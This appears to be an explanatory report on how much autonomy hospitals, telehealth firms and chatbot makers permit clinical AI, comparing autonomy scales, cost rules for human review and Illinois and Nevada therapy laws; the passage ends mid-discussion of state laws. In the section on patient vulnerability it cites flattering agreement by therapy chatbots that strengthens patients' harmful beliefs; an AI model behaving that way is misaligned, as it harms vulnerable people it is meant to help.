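# How much autonomy to permit clinical and conversational AI, and when to require a professional in the loop

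## What does it mean to permit an AI system a given level of autonomy?

Hospitals, telehealth firms and chatbot companies use AI systems for tasks ranging from summarising a patient's record to talking with people in distress. For each use, someone must decide what the system may do by itself, what a licensed professional must approve first, and what must be handed to a person. A system's permitted autonomy is what an organisation allows it to do without a person's prior approval.

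Suppose a patient has taken the same blood pressure tablet for two years, and the prescription runs out next week. Someone has to check that the drug and dose still suit the patient (recent readings, side effects, new medicines, perhaps a blood test) and then send a renewal to the pharmacy. This is a small, routine task, but there are a great many renewals to do. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop on autonomous clinical AI in Washington in November 2025. According to its February 2026 report, about 120 million American adults have high blood pressure, and one in four patients gets it under control.

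An AI system could simply present the readings and refill dates, leaving the clinician to decide and write the prescription. It could draft the renewal and hold it until a clinician signs. This is prior review, meaning that a human reviews every case before the decision takes effect, and it keeps a professional in the loop because nothing happens without a licensed person's signature. The system could also send the renewal itself, with clinicians reading every case that evening (retrospective review) or one case in twenty (sampled review). Or it could act alone, with nobody routinely reading individual cases. The system is autonomous clinical AI once renewals reach the pharmacy before any clinician has looked at them, even if clinicians review them later.

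These arrangements protect different people. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals and gets ten wrong, and suppose (generously) that reviewers spot every error they look at. Prior review stops all ten. Retrospective review also finds all ten, but some of those patients will already have picked up their tablets. Reviewing a one-in-twenty sample finds half an error on average, and about 60% of the time it finds none. The sample does very little for the ten patients, but it gives an estimate of the error rate, which helps whoever sets next month's rules.

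A system that acts alone usually still escalates some cases, meaning it passes them to a human. It does so when a case meets a stated condition, called an escalation trigger, such as a reading above a set limit or a patient reporting a pregnancy. The system therefore nearly always acts alone only on cases that meet no trigger, so its autonomy depends a good deal on who wrote the triggers.

### What a system can do and what it may do

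Researchers who study AI agents mostly use "autonomy" to mean an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how the field measures such systems, defines it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which can be tested on a benchmark. Permitted autonomy depends instead on what people allow the software to do. If a hospital switches off a program's power to send prescriptions, it reduces the program's permitted autonomy without changing its ability.

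An organisation can permit a system less or more autonomy than its capability warrants. PHTI's participants described health systems that are uneasy about moving from some human involvement to little or none, even where the technology is ready. An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and let a poor system act unsupervised, since nothing in the software prevents this.

Several parties can limit an AI system's autonomy. The developer decides what the system can access and states its purpose, which also affects when users may rely on it. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) argues that a doctor may normally rely on a well-functioning diagnostic system, much as they would on a colleague in the operating theatre, but loses that entitlement when using it outside its authorised scope.

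The deployer, such as a hospital or telehealth firm, can set a tighter limit than the developer did. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) describes hospital committees that examine a model and its training data, oversee "shadow" deployments to check its performance, and continue to monitor it once it is in use.

Public authorities also grant permission. A device regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), clears a product for a particular use. That use can include acting without a specialist, as in two examples from Saenz and colleagues: the FDA's clearance of LumineticsCore, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease, and the European approval of ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays. A licensing authority governs who may practise, and so who may prescribe. PHTI's participants listed delegated prescribing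 authority for software among the things that regulation does not yet provide, and some scholars would go further and license the AI itself.

A legislature can set one limit on AI autonomy for everyone. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing, though explicit consent can create an exception. How this right applies in health care depends on what "solely" covers. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* separates assisting tools, which offer a suggestion that the professional may accept or reject, from partially automated systems, which make the medical decision but ask for human input in certain instances, and from fully automated systems.

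In practice, the strictest limit determines how much autonomy a system has. If a developer has built a system that can renew prescriptions on its own, and the law allows it, but the hospital's committee requires a clinician's signature, the system can only draft renewals.

### Three scales and where the renewal falls

People who write about these limits like to number them. PHTI's scale starts from "No AI", which is ordinary care, and has four levels above it, each worked through on blood pressure prescribing:

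- Level 1, assistive: a device displays blood pressure trends, and the clinician reviews them and decides whether to change the medication.
- Level 2, semi-autonomous: the AI analyses the readings and recommends a change, or escalates values that are out of range. A clinician must approve.
- Level 3, supervised autonomy: the AI tells patients to change their dose, following an approved algorithm. Clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold.
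- Level 4, full autonomy: the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight.

PHTI places most products on the market at Level 1 or 2, where randomised trials show better adherence to guidelines and modest falls in blood pressure. PHTI takes these results as growing support for Levels 3 and 4, which seems premature because the trials tested clinicians who had better prompts, not software working without a clinician. For Level 3, PHTI points to pilots of autonomous coaching, but the underlying trial had no control group and gave lifestyle advice, not drugs.

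PHTI also calls Level 4 hypothetical because no FDA-cleared product works without oversight. Yet the same report describes a Utah pilot in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions with no human involvement. These statements are consistent only because renewing a prescription is neither starting nor adjusting one, and because the permission came from a state, not the FDA. Our patient's renewal could have Level 4 supervision (none) but a much narrower scope than Level 4.

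*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses a quite different scale for medical language models, with four levels starting from zero. The scale is meant to match the evidence for a system to what the system may do, because a high score on an exam-style benchmark does not show that a model is safe to use on a ward.

At L0 the system provides information. It can explain what a blood pressure drug does, but it doesn't advice a particular patient, and evaluators check whether its answers are accurate, complete and readable. At L1 it transforms and gathers information, such as by pulling the medication list out of a discharge note, and evaluators check whether it missed or invented anything. At L2 it supports decisions, for example by recommending that a prescription be renewed at the same dose, but it still cannot edit the record. Ye and colleagues want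 evidence at this level on whether the system's reasoning is coherent, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and how often it breaches guidelines. At L3 it is a supervised agent that assembles the results, drafts the order and queues it for sign-off. Evaluators must also check that every order and parameter matches what the clinician intended, and that a log shows who approved what. The demands are cumulative, so the unsolved problems of L0 to L2 remain at L3.

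The scale stops at L3, where nothing takes effect until a clinician has reviewed it. Ye and colleagues mention systems that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps by themselves, but only as a future possibility, and they don't assign these systems a level.

A lower level of autonomy is not always safer. At L2, the clinician has to turn the system's text into orders by hand, which adds work and can introduce copying errors. Having the system draft an order for the clinician to sign removes that risk, but may create another if clinicians sign without reading.

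Much of this builds on an older scale that Bitterman and colleagues proposed for medical AI in 2020. At the time, regulators and doctors mostly sorted algorithms into two categories, assistive and autonomous. Bitterman and colleagues thought two were too few and borrowed from the car industry to define five levels. Verdicchio and Perin list these as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The level depends on who monitors events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrow the setting is.

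The last three names come from driving. Under conditional automation, a car drives itself in stated conditions and the driver must take over when asked. Under high automation, no one needs to take over as long as the car stays within its stated conditions. Under full automation, the car drives itself in all conditions. In the medical version, the clinician is the backup at level 3. A level 5 system could work by itself in any medical setting, which Bitterman and colleagues did not expect to be safe in the near term.

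The analogy with driving is useful but imperfect. A driver supervises one car and has seconds to respond, while a clinician who backs up a renewal system may have days to respond and may be the backup for several thousand patients at once.

None of the three scales mentions our renewal, so the placings below are inferences from the definitions.

| What happens to the renewal | PHTI | Ye and colleagues | Bitterman and colleagues |
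|---|---|---|---|
| AI shows the readings and refill dates | 1 | L1 | 1 |
| AI recommends renewing at the same dose | 2 | L2 | 2 |
| AI drafts the renewal and waits for a signature | 2 | L3 | 2 |
| AI sends it; a clinician reads every case later | 3, most naturally | Off the scale | 3 with a clinician on call, otherwise 4 |
| AI sends it; clinicians read a sample later | 3 or 4, depending on whether a sample counts as oversight | Off the scale | 3 with a clinician on call, otherwise 4 |
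| AI sends it; nobody reads cases routinely | 4, or 3 if clinicians answer safety alerts | Off the scale | 3 with a clinician on call, otherwise 4 |

Bitterman's scale does not separate the bottom three rows, although the differences between them matter a great deal to anyone running a clinic. A program that only renews blood pressure prescriptions also cannot reach level 5 on that scale, however little anyone supervises it, because level 5 requires a system to work in every setting.

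Even people who use the same scale interpret it differently on this point. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* draws on Bitterman's model and classifies IDx-DR, a test for a single eye disease, as fully automated. But under Bitterman's criterion, a test for one disease belongs at level 4 at most.

### Why "Level 3" is not a permission

Unlike aviation, medicine has no agreed levels of automation, as *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) observes, and new scales keep appearing. At Level 3 on Ye and colleagues' scale, the AI writes a draft that waits in a queue for review, while at PHTI's Level 3 it changes a dose and the patient acts on the change the same day. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) defines Level 3 as AI "working alongside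 humans", which could describe almost any arrangement. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has only three levels. At Level 3, its highest, the agent runs a whole workflow, from checking the image to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a human for exceptions. The paper classes this as fully autonomous, but PHTI uses the term supervised for much the same arrangement, in which clinicians step in when a threshold is crossed.

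The same task can be assigned different levels, too. *BehaviorSFT* (2025), whose scale closely follows the driving one, gives adjusting a patient's dose within set parameters as an example of Level 4, while PHTI gives it as an example of Level 3. So a hospital that signs a contract for AI "up to Level 3" could be agreeing to anything from a drafting assistant to an unattended clinic, depending on the scale.

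Like level numbers, the word "autonomous" can mislead. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American doctors use to bill, and its *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, with three levels in the autonomous category. *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, also from the AMA, gives the earlier wording, in which a Level I "autonomous" service offers options that a physician must act on before anything happens. Most people would call that decision support. In May 2026, the panel in charge of the codes accepted revisions meant to sharpen the definitions, but kept the basic structure.

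### What one number leaves out

Unlike the other scales, the billing levels address the timing of review. Under the AMA's revised Level II, the software must allow a "reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action," for example through an alert. Applied to our renewal, the order might wait for a day and go out unless someone objects. A clinician could review and stop it in that time, but nobody would have to, so on a busy day it could go out unreviewed. Under Level III, the software acts at once and continues until a physician intervenes, and the physician monitors over many interventions whether treatment is meeting its goals. A clinic could in good faith describe either arrangement as "physician oversight."

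A single level of autonomy also leaves out scope, because a system need not have the same freedom with every patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that AI act alone on some cases and only support clinicians on others. The paper builds on an earlier scheme in which software reports the scans it is confident are normal and refers the rest. It argues that the split should depend on clinical context as well as confidence. A renewal system designed this way might have two levels of autonomy, acting alone for a patient with steady readings and only drafting renewals for one who has just left hospital.

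The share of tasks a system handles matters as much as how freely it acts. Ye and colleagues would prefer a system that is 99% accurate on 20% of tasks to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of them, provided that each passes the rest to people. Out of 1,000 renewals, the first system would make two errors and the second 160, yet both could have the same autonomy level on any of these scales.

The level of autonomy can also differ between parts of a single task. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends choosing the degree of automation separately for gathering data, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A clinic might automate collecting home readings and messaging the pharmacy, and leave only the judgement in between to a clinician. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, similarly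 asks for separate descriptions of what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves, overrides and stays accountable. Specifying autonomy this way takes more work than writing "Level 2", but the result is much closer to an instruction that someone could follow.

Some scales also account for whether an action can be reversed, while others ignore it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* first lets the machine act on the patient at Level 3, for example by guiding an implant along a path the dentist has approved. That level requires checkpoints before any irreversible step, such as drilling into the jawbone. A wrong prescription renewal is easier to undo, at least for the first few days, because someone can phone the patient. But someone has to notice the error first, so a renewal that no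 one reviews is less reversible than the same renewal under nightly review. A ninety-day supply also leaves more room for harm than a thirty-day one.

Finally, a level of autonomy does not specify who is responsible for a mistake. Where an AI suggests and a clinician confirms or rejects, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Saenz and colleagues report an analysis of eight situations in which a doctor follows or ignores an AI recommendation. The doctor risked liability in two of them, by ignoring correct, standard advice that would have prevented harm or by following wrong, nonstandard advice. Mock jurors often cleared doctors who had followed the bad advice. All eight situations involve a doctor who decides, so the analysis does not cover a renewal that no doctor reviews.

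Verdicchio and Perin doubt that the doctor's share of responsibility falls and the designer's rises with each level of autonomy, because medical software depends at every level on the people who shaped it. In the renewal system, for example, people chose the eligible drugs and decided that a three-month-old reading was recent enough. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* also proposes a sliding scale, but one on which the developer's liability rises with the system's actual independence from meaningful human review, whatever its regulatory label. On that view, a clinician who signs three hundred drafts an hour is not meaningfully reviewing them, so the developer should carry more of the liability than the label "semi-autonomous" suggests.

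Verdicchio and Perin go further and reject full automation in medicine. They grant that some systems may already be as accurate as doctors, but they object on grounds of security and, above all, the patient's right to an explanation, which an opaque system cannot give. The argument about explanation is stronger against a neural network reading a scan than against a prescription renewal that follows a written protocol the patient could read. PHTI's participants left liability unresolved. They noted that the clinician in control has been liable for most medical technology, and that the developer may have to take on liability where no clinician is in control.

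## Which features of a task decide how much autonomy is safe to permit?

A hospital might let software book follow-up appointments by itself but forbid it to change anyone's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. The software may be equally accurate at both tasks, but a mistake with warfarin could do far more damage and might go unnoticed until the patient bled.

### Seven features that matter

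Severity of harm is the first feature to consider. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents into four tiers by how badly and how directly an error could hurt someone. Errors at R0 cause administrative trouble, those at R1 may misinform a patient, those at R2 may influence a diagnosis or treatment plan, and those at R3 may do immediate harm because the agent acts directly or time is short. Booking appointments would normally be R0 and changing a warfarin dose R3. But assigning tiers by type of work can be misleading, because an administrative error such as losing an urgent cancer referral could lead to a patient's death.

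It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. If the software books the wrong appointment, a receptionist can rebook it. If it wrongly tells a patient that a biopsy was clear, a quick phone call can limit the harm but can't fully undo it. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, install or use health care AI. One of them, a professor of medicine, thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up visits allow corrections, but not in the emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

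Safe autonomy also depends on how soon harm appears. Too much insulin can endanger a patient within hours, before an evening review would catch it. A skipped kidney test may do no harm for months, which leaves many chances to correct the mistake. But slow harm can also go unnoticed. The head of a health care AI start-up told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that letting AI write patient histories straight into permanent records would, with enough patients, lead to "terrible mistakes". A wrong allergy entry could stay in a record for years before a doctor relied on it.

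Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, treat the chance of detecting an error before it does harm as part of the risk, along with severity and probability. A prescription with no milligram amount is dangerous, but a pharmacist will probably query it. A dose of 50 milligrams that should have been 25 is harder to catch because it looks normal.

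Good software can make mistakes when the information it receives is poor. A renewal system may follow its protocol exactly but go wrong because the patient measured their blood pressure with a cuff of the wrong size. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron describes how clinicians pick up on tone of voice and shifts in body language. A chatbot that works from typed messages doesn't receive either of these cues.

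The person's vulnerability can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one. Telling most adults that it's fine to skip lunch does little damage, but it might harm someone with an eating disorder. *AI Agents Are Coming*, a paper on language-based AI in psychiatry and counselling, lists missed signs of suicidality or abuse among the clinical risks, along with flattering agreement that strengthens a patient's harmful beliefs. A system with little autonomy can therefore still carry a lot of risk, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats clinical risk as partly independent of the autonomy level.

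Finally, tasks differ in whether they have a clear correct answer. A doctor can check whether a renewal followed the protocol, but can't check in the same way whether a therapist should have challenged a client today or waited a week. Barron distinguishes decisions that rest on measurements, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, from those that rest on trained judgement. Where good clinicians disagree about the answer, nobody can say how often the AI gets it wrong, so it is hard to justify removing review.

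These features interact. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, starts with a base score for autonomy and multiplies it by factors for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients. Multiplying makes more sense than adding because an irreversible action is of little concern if it can't hurt anyone.

### The Allowed Autonomy Level framework

A hospital that has listed a task's features still has to decide what to permit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) offers a procedure for that decision. The researchers work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and their framework is for AI agents in any large organisation.

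Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. The rating caps the Allowed Autonomy Level, so a C3 system can't go above A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given the potential impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they choose a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, they send the system back for redesign. The last column below applies the levels to the prescription renewal, and its entries are inferred from the definitions.

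| Level | What people do | What the AI may do | The renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Call the AI for each small task | Carry out that task only | Fetches recent readings on request |
| A2, "instructions on" | Ask for advice, then act themselves | Recommend | Suggests renewing |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Run a workflow if people approve the actions, can reverse them or have safeguards in place | Drafts for signature, or sends renewals that staff can still cancel |
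| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits, handle exceptions | Run open-ended workflows, including irreversible steps | Manages a clinic's renewals within set limits |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policy in advance | Decide and act within that policy | Runs prescribing across the organisation |

Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to stay at A1 to A3. They describe two of their own systems, which the company holds one level below the cap. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It rates C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only give advice (A2), because engineers can't check its output against an independent source and can't undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well.

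The framework usefully separates permission from capability, and a hospital could do the same. But A3 covers both drafts that wait for a signature and orders that go out unsigned, so the hospital would have to specify which it means. The framework also leaves "Is the risk acceptable?" to each organisation's existing risk questionnaire. The reversibility test is harder to apply than it looks. Zheng and colleagues call the repair jobs reversible, but warn that a bad one can degrade the data silently, so nobody would know to reverse it.

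Experts outside the company take a similar view in a consensus on AI safety that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers, company staff and officials. They accept that people can't approve every action when AI agents carry out long sequences of them. They want human decisions at defined points instead, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, although this principle sets no thresholds. Depending on the action, that could mean approval beforehand, live monitoring, review in batches or review assisted by other AI. Organisations may relax approval as an agent proves reliable. The contributors also warn that people who see too many approval requests start to approve them without scrutiny. A clinic that requires a signature for everything may therefore get less careful signatures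 on the decisions that matter most.

### A rule for when review pays

Comparing the expected loss per case with and without review can give a threshold for requiring it. If the AI makes the wrong decision in a share p of cases and each error does harm H, the expected loss per case without review is p·H.

A reviewer corrects a share d of the errors, leaving harm of p·(1 − d)·H. But review costs c per case in staff time and delay. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. They overrule a share f of the AI's correct decisions, and each wrong overruling does harm h, which adds (1 − p)·f·h. Review is worth having if the total with it is lower than the total without it, which simplifies to:

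**p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·h**

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the cost of review. Both sides must be in the same unit, such as dollars, which means putting a price on harm to patients.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers correct half of all errors (d = 0.5), an error does 10,000 of harm, review costs 15 per case, and reviewers wrongly overrule 2% of correct decisions at a harm of 500 each. The cost of review and the harm from wrong overrulings then total about 25 per case. Review is worthwhile if the AI errs in 1% of cases, because it prevents 50 of harm per case, but not if the AI errs in 0.2%, because it then prevents only 10. The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.5%, or one case in 200.

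The error rate at which review becomes worthwhile varies widely with the task. If an error does 100,000 of harm, review is worthwhile once the AI errs in about 0.05% of cases. If harm stays at its original value but reviewers catch only a tenth of errors, the threshold rises to about 2.5%. The harm caused by delay also belongs in c, which makes emergencies difficult to judge. Errors there do severe harm, which favours review, but so does making a patient wait for it.

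Researchers have derived similar rules in other fields. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives one for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but it omits the term for wrongly overruling the AI. The rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, counts the reviewer's misses and false alarms. It also sets different thresholds for different AI answers, because the possible mistakes differ in how much harm they do. A clinic should do the same, since wrongly renewing a drug and wrongly refusing it harm patients in different ways.

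Review can also be partial. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI drafts. Each lookup took three minutes, and each error that slipped through meant ten hours lost. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so a full check, at 27 minutes, was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the errors, so by the same arithmetic it was better than no check if more than about 1.6% of drafts contained one. Likewise, a quick look at the riskiest line of a prescription may be worthwhile when a full chart review isn't.

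The rule can also help a clinic choose between prior and retrospective review. Suppose prior review has a burden of 15 per case, 5 of which comes from keeping patients waiting. Reviewing the same cases that evening would avoid the 5, but some harm would already have happened. At a 1% error rate, prior review prevents 50 of harm per case, so evening review is better only if it prevents more than 45. It might for a blood pressure tablet, but almost certainly wouldn't for insulin.

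The assumption that each error stays in its own case needs particular care in medicine. If one AI system records a false allergy, the next may rely on that record and pick the wrong antibiotic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by having the harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. The lowest-cost policy in that model is to review everything or nothing if errors don't spread, but when they do, some review can be worthwhile even if the harm from a single action is below the cost of reviewing it. In the paper's worked example, harm per action is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is still to review about a fifth of actions.

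### Unknown error rates, rare disasters and answerability

The error rate p is often unknown, especially for a new system. A clinic can estimate it from reviewed cases, but Lonkar proves that the upper limit on the risk stays above zero even after a test with no errors. An average can also hide a high-risk group. For example, if the AI errs in 0.1% of 900 routine renewals and 1.1% of 100 renewals for patients who have just left hospital, the overall rate is 0.2%. At that rate, review isn't worthwhile on the numbers above, but it clearly is for the 100 renewals after a hospital stay. Clinics also need to measure the reviewers' catch rate d, since people who trust the software may catch far fewer than half of its errors.

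Rare catastrophes are a bigger problem for the rule because they can make up most of H, the average harm of an error, yet their frequency is almost impossible to measure. Suppose that one error in 1,000 kills a patient, and that the clinic puts the harm of a death at 10 million. This doubles the average harm of an error to 20,000. With an error rate of 0.2%, review is still not quite worthwhile (20 against about 25). If one error in 100 is fatal, the average harm is 110,000 and review is clearly worthwhile (110 against about 25). A clinic that handles 1,000 renewals a week would see a death about once a decade in the first case and about once a year in the second. It could easily run for a year or more without knowing which case it was in. A faulty software update could also repeat one error across thousands of patients in a day, which an average per case doesn't show.

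When the worst outcome is death and nobody knows how often it would happen, it seems sensible to keep prior review until good evidence supports removing it, even if the best guess is that removing it now would be better. Nicholas Jacobson, whose trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot used human monitoring, takes roughly this position in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection. Jacobson would tie the amount of oversight to the evidence of safety and efficacy, and thinks no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care.

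Others object to the whole calculation because they want a human to answer for each decision. In the same collection, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman holds that a human must always be in the loop, partly because he knows of no study of real outcomes that has shown AI to be safe and effective in mental health care. Better studies could remove that reason. The law professor Hank Greely thinks it foolish to say "always" in such a fast-moving field. He puts the burden of proof on AI's promoters, but if they show that AI does at least as well alone, he would not require a human in its direct use. He would still have humans decide whether and how to use AI.

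Even when a system's average error rate is low, a harmed patient may want a person who can explain what happened and face consequences for it. But that person need not have approved the individual case. A chief pharmacist can answer for a dispensing process without checking every box of tablets. Requiring a signature can also expose the signer to blame without giving them much control. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues said that surgeons may distrust a tool because they remain "on the hook" for the result. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for the failures of an opaque system. The AMA published its own proposal for dividing responsibility in late October 2026, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). Answerability is a strong reason to name a responsible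 person for every system, but a much weaker reason to require a signature on every case.

### Permit tasks, not products

Almost every number in the rule is specific to a task. A blood pressure product might renew prescriptions, propose new doses and remind patients to take their tablets, and each of these tasks has its own error rate, harm and cost of review. One level of autonomy for the whole product would be too loose for the dose changes or too strict for the reminders. Barron recommends defining the clinical task first and then comparing the AI with how people do it. He would confidently delegate booking follow-ups or giving standard advice on sleep, but expects significant human oversight of a definitive diagnosis.

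The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, a software company, decided how much autonomy to give its IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests (60% of the total) without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

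Broader categories are simpler to write down but lose these distinctions. IMDA itself suggests human approval for final decisions in high-risk domains such as health care, which, taken literally, would include a routine renewal as well as a cancer diagnosis. *From Algorithm to Bedside* similarly puts all autonomous prescribing in a "red zone" of uses to avoid without formal evidence and governance. That is a reasonable default before there is any evidence, but evidence about one kind of prescribing shouldn't be used to permit the other kinds.

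Several groups now define permissions more narrowly. In October 2026 the AMA released a framework built on four questions about which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) assigns an autonomy level to each pairing of a task and an action within its workflow. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, is more specific still, granting autonomy for a type of task under one version of a care pathway in one unit's context. Permission granted on a quiet ward wouldn't automatically apply in intensive care, or on the same ward after the care pathway changes.

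The main difficulty is that tasks don't always stay separate. Someone who opens a chatbot to move an appointment may mention that they want to die, so the product needs some safeguards that apply to every task. Software may also be able to do more than its permitted task. *VITAL* bases its risk score on every action an agent could plausibly take through its tools and credentials if the controls failed. By that standard, a renewal system whose login can prescribe any drug is much riskier than its task suggests. IMDA recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool over instructing the agent not to use it. A hospital that wants its software only to renew prescriptions should therefore give it a login that can't start new ones.

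## When must a licensed professional make or approve the decision?

The law may require a licensed professional regardless of how a hospital weighs harm, reversibility and error rates. In the United States, most of these laws come from the states, because states license doctors and therapists. The most direct ones so far cover mental health. Some restrict who may offer therapy, others restrict only what a company may call its product, and a few also limit which software therapists may use at work.

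### What Illinois prohibits

The Illinois *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, by AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI only for what the Act calls administrative support and supplementary support.

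The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". "Improve" on its own might cover a meditation class, but the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. A chatbot can't qualify as peer support, which the Act defines as coming from a person with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

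Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, finding outside resources for a client, and analysing anonymised data for signs of progress, subject to a professional's review. Neither may involve therapeutic communication, meaning any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. The Act's examples include offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress. If the Act is read literally, a clinic's booking assistant might break the law by expressing sympathy to a client who mentions a bad week when asking for an earlier appointment.

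A licensed professional may not allow AI to do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

The rules allow software to draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it. They prohibit the other uses even with a therapist's review, so a therapist who read every message from a chatbot to a client would still break the rule on direct interaction.

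The rule on detecting emotions is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. A program might scan a client's messages between sessions and alert the therapist to possible suicidal thoughts. This is arguably detecting a mental state, which would make the program illegal even though it only brings a human in sooner. The Act doesn't define "detect", so the regulator may read the rule more narrowly.

Clients must consent if AI provides supplementary support and the therapist records or transcribes the session. The therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and the client must explicitly agree in writing. Clients can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count as consent, and neither does closing a pop-up.

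The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't specify whether a chatbot that talks to 5,000 people commits one violation or 5,000, and it doesn't give clients a right to sue.

The Act's definition of "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists, but excludes physicians. On a literal reading, the limits on using AI don't bind psychiatrists. But the same reading would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

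### Three products under the Illinois Act

The Act doesn't name any products, so the results below are inferences from its wording.

A therapist may use a tool that listens to therapy sessions and drafts the notes if the client consents in writing, because therapy notes are on the list of supplementary support. The therapist remains fully responsible for what the tool produces. If the developer then adds a feature that suggests a treatment plan, the therapist must approve each plan. If the next update labels parts of the transcript "anxious" or "low mood", the therapist probably has to switch that feature off. A clinic that checked the tool when it bought it could therefore end up breaking the law after a software update.

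A wellness chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose anyone can download one that teaches breathing exercises, asks how users slept and offers encouragement. No licensed professional is using it with clients, so the four prohibitions don't apply. The chatbot is legal if it counts as self-help material and doesn't claim to offer therapy. A breathing exercise would probably count as self-help. But a six-week programme that asks about panic attacks and adjusts its exercises to the answers looks much more like treatment, regardless of how the app store listing describes it.

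If a therapist gives clients the same chatbot to use between sessions, its encouragement becomes emotional support in a professional setting, which the therapist may not allow. Clients would then have less access to the chatbot under a therapist's care than on their own, even though the therapist could notice if it was doing harm.

A product marketed as an AI therapist is illegal however well it performs. Hiring therapists to supervise it wouldn't make it legal, since they aren't allowed to let AI hold therapeutic conversations. Nor would clearance from a device regulator, at least under the Act itself, which makes no exception for cleared products. The law is less clear for general-purpose assistants. Many people tell them about their divorces and panic attacks, but the developers may never have offered therapy.

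### What the other states do

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) came into full effect a month before the Illinois Act. It restricts clinicians more and, in one respect, companies less. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes, and must check the accuracy of anything it generates about records or sessions. Illinois lets a therapist approve an AI-drafted treatment plan, but Nevada has no such rule. Nevada's limits also cover psychiatrists by name. A clinician who breaks these limits commits unprofessional conduct and faces discipline from the licensing board.

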